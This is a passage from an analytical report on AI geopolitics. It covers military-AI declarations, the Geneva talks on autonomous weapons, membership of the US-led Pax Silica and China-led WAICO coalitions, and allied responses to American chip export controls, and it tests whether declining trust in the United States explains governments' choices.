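| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Refused |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Refused | Refused |

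China refused to endorse the Seoul text mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States refused to endorse the A Coruña text as part of a general policy change. A month earlier, its military had promised in a published AI strategy to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

Of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña, 35 signed the text there. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's foreign ministry, now lists 45 endorsers, so the first headlines exaggerated the drop, but the total is still well below Seoul's. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported several explanations. Several attendees and delegates said tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign. A UN researcher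 who advised on the text said some governments were uncomfortable with its more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. According to RSIS, the summit also took place later than planned, and the subject had lost momentum.

The delegates' remark about transatlantic tension is the most direct evidence in these records that relations with the United States affected what governments did, but it fits two explanations. Some governments may have declined to sign out of distrust, wanting to keep their military options open because they no longer counted on American protection. Others may still have depended on that protection and avoided endorsing a text that the White House disliked. Neither explanation involves a state rejecting an American proposal.

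The list of endorsers gives slightly more support to the second. Denmark, Canada and Sweden, which have some of the strongest reasons to distrust the United States, endorsed the text. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, did not. But Finland, Romania and Ukraine also have reason to fear Russia, and they endorsed it.

The United States also reversed itself in the General Assembly. It supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor in October 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and American forces. The sponsors are both American allies and were continuing work that the previous US administration had helped to start, so it would be odd to describe them as turning against the United States.

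Mexico proposed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state, including the United States, voted against it or abstained. Russia, China, Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons to protect, so their agreement with the United States doesn't show whether they trust it.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, offer a better test because the United States had its own alternative. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. In October, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil had asked for a group of experts to negotiate a text over 25 days in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding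 Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law. It proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, but the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. After an all-night session, the conference agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

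Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for the lack of a treaty mandate. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) expected both countries to resist, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) blamed both for the outcome. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) also names both in its title, but it describes Russia blocking the agenda on the first day and refusing the word "negotiate" on the last. Because Russia refused, the United States didn't need to, so we can't tell whether it would have blocked a mandate alone, against most of its allies.

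Most governments at the conference preferred a binding treaty to what the United States was offering. But their stated reason was that autonomous weapons raise entirely new problems, and many of them had wanted such rules for years. Austria brought the issue to the General Assembly in 2023, when Biden was president and American standing was much higher. Governments that already wanted a treaty then did not adopt that position because of Trump. Britain did not back the call by the 50 states, although fewer than half of its public have a favourable view of the United States.

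The disagreement may now move to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text and no state has a veto. Just Security predicted loud calls for such a move if the Geneva talks fell short. Governments would then have to vote openly for or against a treaty that the United States opposes, and those that depend on American protection would find it harder to avoid taking sides.

### Isolation and rejection

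In most of these cases, the United States isolated itself by declining texts that other governments had written or already agreed to, and those governments carried on without it. Other states' support is stronger evidence about trust in the United States in some cases than in others.

| Text | Who proposed it | US position | What support from other states shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | For | Acceptance of an American text, before trust fell |
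| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | United States | For | The same |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | France | Declined | Acceptance of a French text |
| UN panel appointments, 2026 | UN Secretary-General | Against | Loyalty to an earlier agreement |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | India | For | Willingness to sign alongside the United States |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | REAIM organisers | Declined | Willingness to go ahead without the United States |
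| Treaty on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Group of 50 states | Preferred a non-binding text | Preference for a treaty over an American alternative |

Both clear cases of acceptance come from the Biden years, and the United States has since put much less effort into this kind of diplomacy. We therefore have no good comparison of how states responded to the same American offer before and after trust fell.

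A state's rate of agreement with the United States at the UN can change only because the United States votes differently. If a state votes for all ten AI resolutions every year, and the United States votes for eight of them one year and two the next, their agreement falls from 80 to 20 percent even though the state's votes have not changed. Goldsmith and Horiuchi could use agreement at the UN to study the effect of opinion because they compared countries in the same year, when the American votes were the same for everyone. A researcher comparing 2024 with 2026 would first need to remove the effect of American reversals.

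If distrust drove votes, the countries that lost the most trust in the United States should also have moved furthest from American positions. Canada and Sweden, for example, should have moved further than Japan or Israel. The vote on the panel shows no sign of this, since it had support both from governments whose publics view the United States favorably and from governments whose publics do not. That fits the prediction that votes follow long-held policy positions. We would also expect this result when governments risked nothing by their vote and few voters at home heard about it, so distrust could still matter where the stakes are higher.

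The Declaration on AI Opportunity of June 2026 is one of the few American texts since 2025 that other governments could accept or refuse. The United States and 34 others signed it, compared with the 54 countries that had backed the Political Declaration by 2024. This drop does not necessarily reflect distrust, because the two texts cover different subjects. Helberg also unveiled the newer one at a meeting of a coalition with about two dozen members, while the older one had more than a year to collect signatures.

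## Who joined the American and Chinese AI coalitions

Since December 2025, the United States and China have each founded a coalition on AI. More than twenty governments have joined the American one, and Kazakhstan has joined both. Joining a coalition may offend the rival power, so it is a somewhat bigger commitment than signing a summit declaration. If governments were acting on distrust of the United States, we might expect them to have stayed out of the American coalition or preferred the Chinese one.

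### What the members signed

Seven countries adopted the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 (The Korea Times, 2025). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the coalition was always more about AI than semiconductors, since the declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. Some commentators saw it instead as a group for enforcing chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

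The declaration is non-binding, but according to Reuters the United States wants to draw members into joint projects and export controls, and to make them less reliant on adversaries for minerals, chips and models. In return, members gain access to shared investment opportunities. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results after the second summit in June 2026. The main ones were a training project with Stanford University and a pilot to modernise ports and customs in Panama. A planned investment fund would include SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates.

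At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Helberg called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and Reuters calls it the AI Opportunity Statement. In the official text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "aim" to champion pro-growth regulation, "plan" to deepen cooperation on supply chains and will "explore" exporting AI technology together. They promise no money and set no deadlines. They do not mention China or staying out of other organisations, and they welcome both open and closed models.

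A country can sign the Pax Silica Summit joint statement without joining the coalition. Bahrain did so, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

China's coalition is a standing organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that China had proposed the organisation a year earlier but failed to secure formal approval. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a platform for cooperating on innovation and narrowing the digital divide.

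China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If all the places went to the other 36 countries that had signed the agreement by August, each country would get about 28 a year.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
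|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 29 at first, at least 37 by August 2026 |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Symbolic joint statement | Agreement founding an international organisation |
| What a signatory takes on | Cooperation on supply chains, and American pressure to align export controls | Support for light regulation and private investment | Membership of a body for cooperation on AI |
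| What it can hope for | Investment, joint projects, a place in supply chains | Closer ties with the United States | Training, infrastructure, a voice in setting standards |

### The two lists

Announcements and news reports identify 23 of the 25 Pax Silica signatories and about half of WAICO's founders.

| Coalition | Joined | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
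| Pax Silica | By the end of June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Philippines, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Pax Silica | 31 July 2026 | Italy |
| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela and 15 others, ten of them African |
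| WAICO | 30–31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) is the source for the eight later WAICO signatures. Bean counts Taiwan as part of Pax Silica, in addition to 24 countries and the European Union.

Pax Silica more than tripled its membership during the months when Pew found opinion of the United States falling. Nine new parties joined on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The export controls on Anthropic's models came the same month. One of the nine was the European Union, which was stressing its digital sovereignty at the time. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it expected better coordination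 among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business.

Italy is an even clearer case of a government joining despite a quarrel. Reuters' *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026) reported the decision while Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Trump were in open dispute. Italy had already signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and five weeks later it signed the declaration.

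Distrust may still have had an effect. If Drezner is right about bargaining advantage, the European Union could have distrusted the United States more in June than in December and therefore had a stronger reason to join, to protect its access to American technology.

Joining WAICO is no better a sign of trust in China. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei all signed despite having competing claims with China in the South China Sea. The Philippines, which also has such a dispute, joined Pax Silica instead.

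### Membership compared with trust

If public trust strongly influenced who joined, people in member countries should trust the United States more than people elsewhere do. The table shows whether each country belongs to Pax Silica and what share of its respondents trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in the 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues.

| Members | Trust the US on AI | Non-members | Trust the US on AI |
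|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 70% | Nigeria | 79% |
| India | 64% | Kenya | 62% |
| South Korea | 58% | Indonesia | 54% |
| Japan | 41% | South Africa | 50% |
| Germany | 33% | Canada | 33% |
| Australia | 30% | Mexico | 24% |
| | | Turkey | 23% |

The means are:

Members: (70 + 64 + 58 + 41 + 33 + 30) / 6 = 296 / 6 = 49.3 percent

Non-members: (79 + 62 + 54 + 50 + 33 + 24 + 23) / 7 = 325 / 7 = 46.4 percent

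Members trust the United States more by only about 3 points, a small gap compared with the differences within each group. Australia helped to found Pax Silica although only 30 percent of Australians trusted the United States on AI, and Germany joined although only 33 percent of Germans did. Nigeria and Kenya have not joined, although 79 percent of Nigerians and 62 percent of Kenyans trusted the United States on AI. Indonesia, where 54 percent did, helped to found WAICO.

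The gap also depends on individual countries. Without Nigeria, the non-members' mean falls to 41 percent and the gap grows to about 8 points. Without Israel, the members' mean falls to 45.2 percent, slightly below the non-members' mean.

Sweden, where 25 percent trusted the United States, may be one of the two signatories missing from the list above. Counting it as a member lowers the members' mean to 45.9 percent, and counting it as a non-member lowers the non-members' mean to 43.8 percent. The comparison also assumes that neither missing signatory is Kenya, Nigeria or Turkey.

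Most of the other countries that Pew surveyed are European, and a rough way to include them is to give each the European median of 34.5 percent. This adds four members (Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) and four countries that have apparently not signed for themselves (France, Hungary, Poland and Spain). The means become 43.4 percent for members and 42.1 percent for the others. This division is debatable because the four countries counted as non-members belong to the European Union, which is a member.

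Brazil and Argentina don't support the idea that trust explains which coalition a country joins, either. People in both countries trusted the United States more than they trusted the European Union on AI, but Brazil helped found WAICO and Argentina joined Pax Silica.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the cause

With only thirteen countries, a real effect of 10 points would probably go undetected. The shares vary so much within each group that a gap smaller than about 23 points could easily be due to chance, even if Pew had picked the countries at random from all the world's countries.

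Pew mostly surveys large countries rather than a random sample, and it left out ten of the 21 foreign countries named above as Pax Silica members, including Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Adding the opinions of people in small, rich states could change the members' mean considerably.

The American invitations are a bigger problem, because a country outside Pax Silica may have refused to join or may never have been invited. If the United States invited only governments whose publics trusted it, members would have more trusting publics than non-members even if trust did not affect any government's decision to accept. If it instead invited mainly countries with advanced chip industries, and their publics happened to be sceptical, members' mean trust would be low even if trust had made each invited government more likely to accept.

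To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to know which countries the United States invited and which declined. Canada, for example, attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but has not joined. Bean treats its absence as a fault in the American choice of members, but someone who knew only the polls might attribute it to Canadian distrust.

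The same comparison would be weaker still for WAICO, because Brazil and Indonesia were the only founders named above in Pew's 2025 survey. Most Indonesians trusted China on AI, which fits their government's decision to join, but most also trusted the United States.

### Allies, minerals, chips and money

Defence alliances fit the membership list better than trust does. Four of the six members in the table (Australia, Germany, Japan and South Korea) have a defence treaty with the United States, compared with two of the seven non-members (Canada and Turkey). Just before the first summit, the Japanese and American governments called their economic cooperation an "indispensable part" of the alliance (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*). If the Japanese government saw Pax Silica this way, it had a strong reason to join, whatever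 the public thought about American AI regulation.

But India, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states have no such treaty, so alliances don't fully explain who joined. These states have other things the coalition needs. Kazakhstan, like Chile, has minerals, the Gulf states have money and energy, and India has a large market and many engineers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are essential to making advanced chips. Kenya and Nigeria have no comparable chip industry or investment funds, which could explain why they are outside the coalition despite their high trust in the United States.

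Minerals alone do not predict which side a country joins. Indonesia has the nickel and copper that the United States wants, but it joined the Chinese organisation. It is also hard to tell how investment relates to membership, because both powers spend money on countries outside their coalitions. Bean reports that the second phase of the Panama port scheme is meant to include Indonesia. AidData, a research group at the university William & Mary, found Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to ABC News. That is about twice the number of countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by August.

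A better study would compare countries with similar alliances and industries but different levels of trust. Australia and South Korea fit this description fairly well, as both are American allies in the Pacific that trade heavily with China. South Koreans were almost twice as likely as Australians to trust the United States on AI, but both joined on the first day.

### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

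Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June 2026 and travelled to Shanghai three weeks later for the WAICO ceremony. The day after the ceremony, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai AI conference, ahead of the UN Secretary-General, and opened his speech in Mandarin. He said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI.

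According to RUSI, this is because Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and its government hopes AI will become a new export industry. It depends on the United States mainly for chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The data centre complex planned at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, would use 100,000 more Nvidia chips. China supplies other parts of the system, and ABC News reports that Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

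Kazakhstan's uranium also gives it bargaining power with the United States. Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Both countries would have something to lose if the United States expelled Kazakhstan from its coalition.

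This is hedging. As Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, puts it, "Everyone is hedging." But distrust of Trump's America explains little of it. Kazakhstan has long practised what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy, keeping useful relations with all the competing powers, and it would probably have tried to join both coalitions even if American standing had never fallen. Its officials may have learned from the wait for an export licence not to rely on a single supplier, though they also couldn't get Nvidia's chips without American approval.

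### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to make countries choose between the American coalition and conflicting initiatives. Reuters had seen a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that could not be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China.

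The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". There is still no public evidence that it sent the letter.

It later took much the same position publicly in its October statement to the Associated Press. The draft ruled out membership of a rival initiative, which is easy to check, whereas the public statement ruled out "substantively engaging" in one, which could be more lenient or stricter. Kazakhstan could argue that it has done little since signing the WAICO agreement. A country that never joined WAICO but sent hundreds of officials to Chinese courses might find it harder to argue that it hasn't substantively engaged.

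No state is known to have left either coalition because of the letter or the statement. On 22 October, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO. The threat has not visibly disrupted Kazakhstan's business with American firms either. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, the state telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre. Firebird is the American developer behind the Ekibastuz project.

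The lack of any reaction is weak evidence about how governments will respond to a real ultimatum, since they may never have received one. Some may also have privately dropped plans to join WAICO. The best evidence of that would be a country that had announced its interest in joining and then stopped mentioning it.

### Indonesia and Singapore

Indonesia joined only the Chinese organisation, but its government says it wants to work with both China and the United States. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that the government hopes for training, infrastructure and a larger role in global AI governance. Indonesia's recent trade agreement with the United States requires it to consult the Americans before entering any digital trade pact that could jeopardise US interests. Analysts are somewhat less optimistic than the government, and warn that membership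 could limit Indonesia's access to American models.

Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said in October that "we should be able to be part of both" sides and "choose the best system", according to ABC News.

Singapore may be a more important case. It is a founding member of Pax Silica, its state investor Temasek is one of the planned fund's backers, and Anthropic is opening an office there. ABC News reported in late October, two months after the leak, that Singapore was also considering joining WAICO. A government that took the draft letter as a firm American decision would have had good reason to publicly rule out joining.

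### The argument over exclusive membership

The American case for making countries choose is partly about security, because a supply chain is hard to protect if one partner also shares plans, equipment or data with the rival the others are trying to exclude. The Times of Central Asia, which is sympathetic to Kazakhstan's position, calls this concern understandable. The case is also about bargaining. Reuters reports that the United States hopes to starve China of resources in the race to build the most capable AI. A mineral producer that can sell to both sides, and receive benefits from both, has little reason to help with that.

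The strength of this argument depends on what WAICO does. Courses and conferences in Shanghai would pose little danger to a chip supply chain, but a shared technical standard or Chinese equipment in a data centre full of Nvidia chips could be a concern. The Times of Central Asia reasonably asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether it affects any particular Pax Silica project. The United States could deal with many such conflicts project by project, without asking any country to resign.

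García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can use policy to separate hardware supply chains, but that complete separation is impossible because software crosses borders so easily. A state could leave WAICO, stay in Pax Silica and keep downloading Chinese models.

Critics also argue that an ultimatum would make the United States look less trustworthy. The China analyst Rui Ma wrote that the world was watching one side weaponise supply chains while the other promoted open technology, and warned that alliances are not permanent, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Her contrast somewhat overstates China's openness, since Reuters reports that the Chinese government is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models. But China accepted Kazakhstan as a founding member of its coalition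 three weeks after that country had joined Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the two powers differ because China has to win over other countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies.

The health ministry's calculation gives the criticism some support. If the United States threatens to exclude a partner for joining another organisation, the ministry has reason to think a cut-off is more likely. It might obey for now but pay for a fallback. The United States could then gain a more exclusive coalition whose members were quietly preparing to depend on it less.

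The threat is rather weak if it means only expulsion from Pax Silica, which has so far delivered little. It becomes serious if a government thinks its chip licences are also at risk, but neither the draft as reported nor the public statement makes that link. Kazakhstan could hardly fill the data halls at Ekibastuz without Nvidia chips, whereas it could manage without a seat at Pax Silica summits.

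## Why governments go along with American chip export controls

Most of the governments that the United States needs have gone along with its export controls, several of them while their publics were losing trust in the United States. Refusing the controls is riskier than refusing to sign a declaration. One reason governments go along is that American law also applies to many foreign companies.

### How the controls reach foreign companies

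The simplest control is a licence, which a company must get from the Commerce Department before it ships an advanced AI chip to a restricted country. For the most sensitive items, the department starts from a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse the licence. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that it considers a danger to American security or foreign policy, and their suppliers need licences too.

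These licences would achieve little if Chinese buyers could get the same goods from Japan or South Korea. American law therefore also covers foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods with no American parts, because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the first Trump administration applied the rule in 2020 to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, and the Biden administration extended it in 2024 to more chips and to the machines that make them.

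Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million chipmaking machine with $1 million of American parts. That 10 percent share is below the usual threshold for requiring an American licence. But the machine's control unit contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, as nearly every chip factory does. Under the 2024 rule, that one chip can be enough to require an American licence for a sale to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says the rule could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment in the world.

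The United States prefers that allies pass matching laws, and it gives them an incentive to do so under the 2024 rule. Under that rule, a Japanese company needs no American licence to export from Japan as long as Japan's controls are equivalent. The Commerce Department listed 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the EU, as exempt from some of the restrictions. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list.

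American officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea a reason to pass its own controls. But CSIS also thought South Korea's government might be comfortable with the American rule, because China would be less likely to retaliate against a country that had not chosen the restriction. If so, a government can prefer being coerced to agreeing, and its failure to pass its own controls is poor evidence that it objects to the American ones.

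### Britain's reversal on Huawei

The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment shows that the United States can achieve much more with chips than with persuasion. The first Trump administration urged its allies to keep Huawei out of their new mobile networks, arguing that the Chinese government could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. Australia excluded the company in 2018, according to Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G*. In January 2020, Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of its networks but allow it up to 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones to the masts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, this made it politically easier for undecided European governments to do the same.

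On 15 May 2020, the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips. Two months later, Britain banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributes the decision to the new American sanctions.

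Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its reasoning. Since 2010, Britain had managed the risk from Huawei's equipment partly through a Huawei-owned centre in Banbury that inspected the equipment under British supervision. The new American rule could have stopped Huawei from sending the centre its products and designs. It also cut Huawei off from the processors it had designed for itself. The company could fit generic processors into equipment not built for them, or develop chips without any American technology, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, the inspectors would have had to vouch for hurried and unfamiliar designs.

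The dates help separate the possible motives. In January, British officials already considered Huawei a high-risk supplier but thought they could manage the danger. American pressure had not yet led to a ban, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for eight months. The big change between January and July was that Huawei lost its supply of chips. This isn't a perfect test, because ministers also faced a revolt in their own party. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the ban as giving in to the United States and to many Conservative members of parliament. A technical explanation may also have suited a government that did not want to accuse China or seem to obey Trump.

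By July 2020, the American government had made Huawei a worse supplier than it had been in January, so Britain did not need to trust the United States more to change its policy. Germany moved more slowly. Its operators faced the same uncertainty about Huawei's chips, but the government did not agree with them on removing Huawei's equipment until July 2024, and it allowed until the end of 2029 for part of the work.

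### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The United States needed more active help with chipmaking equipment, because some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines and has never shipped one to China. But it has sold many of its older deep ultraviolet machines there, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used such machines to make AI chips for Huawei by printing a layer in several passes.

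In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to advanced Chinese chip factories, and in January 2023 it persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to join. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. In February, Japan's industry minister still said that his country had not decided on any new restrictions (METI transcript), but Japan issued its rules in May.

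| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First new controls in force | September 2023 | July 2023, on 23 kinds of equipment |
| Later changes | Widened twice, most recently in April 2025 to cover more inspection machines | More chipmaking tools in May 2025, an overhaul of supplementary controls in October 2025, and a rule on equipment containing certain reprogrammable chips in February 2026 |
| Official reason | National and international security | International peace and security |
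| Destinations | All countries outside the EU, with a decision on each application | All countries |

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government said it was acting because the United States had asked. The Dutch government told parliament in 2023 that technological developments and the geopolitical context made the controls necessary. A Japanese official told Reuters, according to the business site Verdict, that there was "an odd discomfort" with the American rules because Japan preferred to control an item without naming a country. These statements are weak evidence of motive, since both governments wanted to avoid offending China. But the timing suggests the American request mattered a good deal.

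Cooperation did not visibly weaken as trust in the United States fell. Japan tightened its controls four times between July 2023 and February 2026, even as fewer Japanese called the United States a reliable partner. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese seller of export-control software, found no further amendment by November 2026. Japan's case fits the theory that states respond to threats. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, which gave the Japanese government new reasons to want American help even if it trusted the United States less. A transcript from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry shows that the ministry was studying how much the ban would affect supplies of rare earths.

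The last extension of Dutch chip export controls took effect in April 2025, before much of the fall in American standing. Since then, the Netherlands has only kept its existing rules. Because Dutch officials decide on each export licence separately, they could have begun approving more of ASML's sales to China without any change to the published rules.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The Dutch government has refused to go along with the next American demand. In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. According to *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the US government would identify the machines that China cannot produce, then press the countries that make them to adopt equivalent controls. If those countries did not comply within 150 days (240 in the version a House committee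 approved), the United States would impose its own rules on their exports. The bill also covers repairs, training and software updates for machines that Chinese factories already own.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, does not dispute the American worry about China. He told parliament in written answers that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports. He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and objected to the United States legislating for other countries (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). In June he signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same week that he lobbied Washington against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

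The dispute intensified when American lawmakers tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, then said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch outlets describe it in much the same way. On 2 December, The Hague Insider reported that Prime Minister Jetten had called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip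 restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Congress may not decide until 2027, according to IO+ (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

Money could explain much of the Dutch resistance. China provided 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports an estimate by the company's finance chief that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion at the 2025 level. The Dutch might well have fought the MATCH Act even under a president they trusted. The American demand also became harsher just as trust fell, so we can't tell how the Dutch would have answered a milder request, like the one in 2023, when trust was low.

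Distrust may also play a role. In July 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved sales of two models of American AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Dutch could reasonably worry that the White House would trade the restrictions away after ASML had given up its Chinese customers. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology, according to IO+. If so, the controls would themselves be a cause of distrust, and a correlation between distrust and resistance would not show which came first.

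The Dutch government does not seem to be planning open defiance. According to Reuters reporting in Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, the government would ask the United States not to enforce the bill if it becomes law, and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly with countermeasures. Even if ASML complied, it could face penalties from China. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows penalties against foreign companies that help carry out another state's extraterritorial laws.

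### Three tiers of customers

The Dutch and Japanese disputes concern countries that supply equipment, but most governments deal with American controls as customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted nearly all of these governments into three groups. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

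| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | No licence needed for most purchases |
| 2 | Most of the world | Approved data centres, with limits on the total computing power a company could install in each country |
| 3 | China, Russia, North Korea and other restricted states | Presumption of denial |

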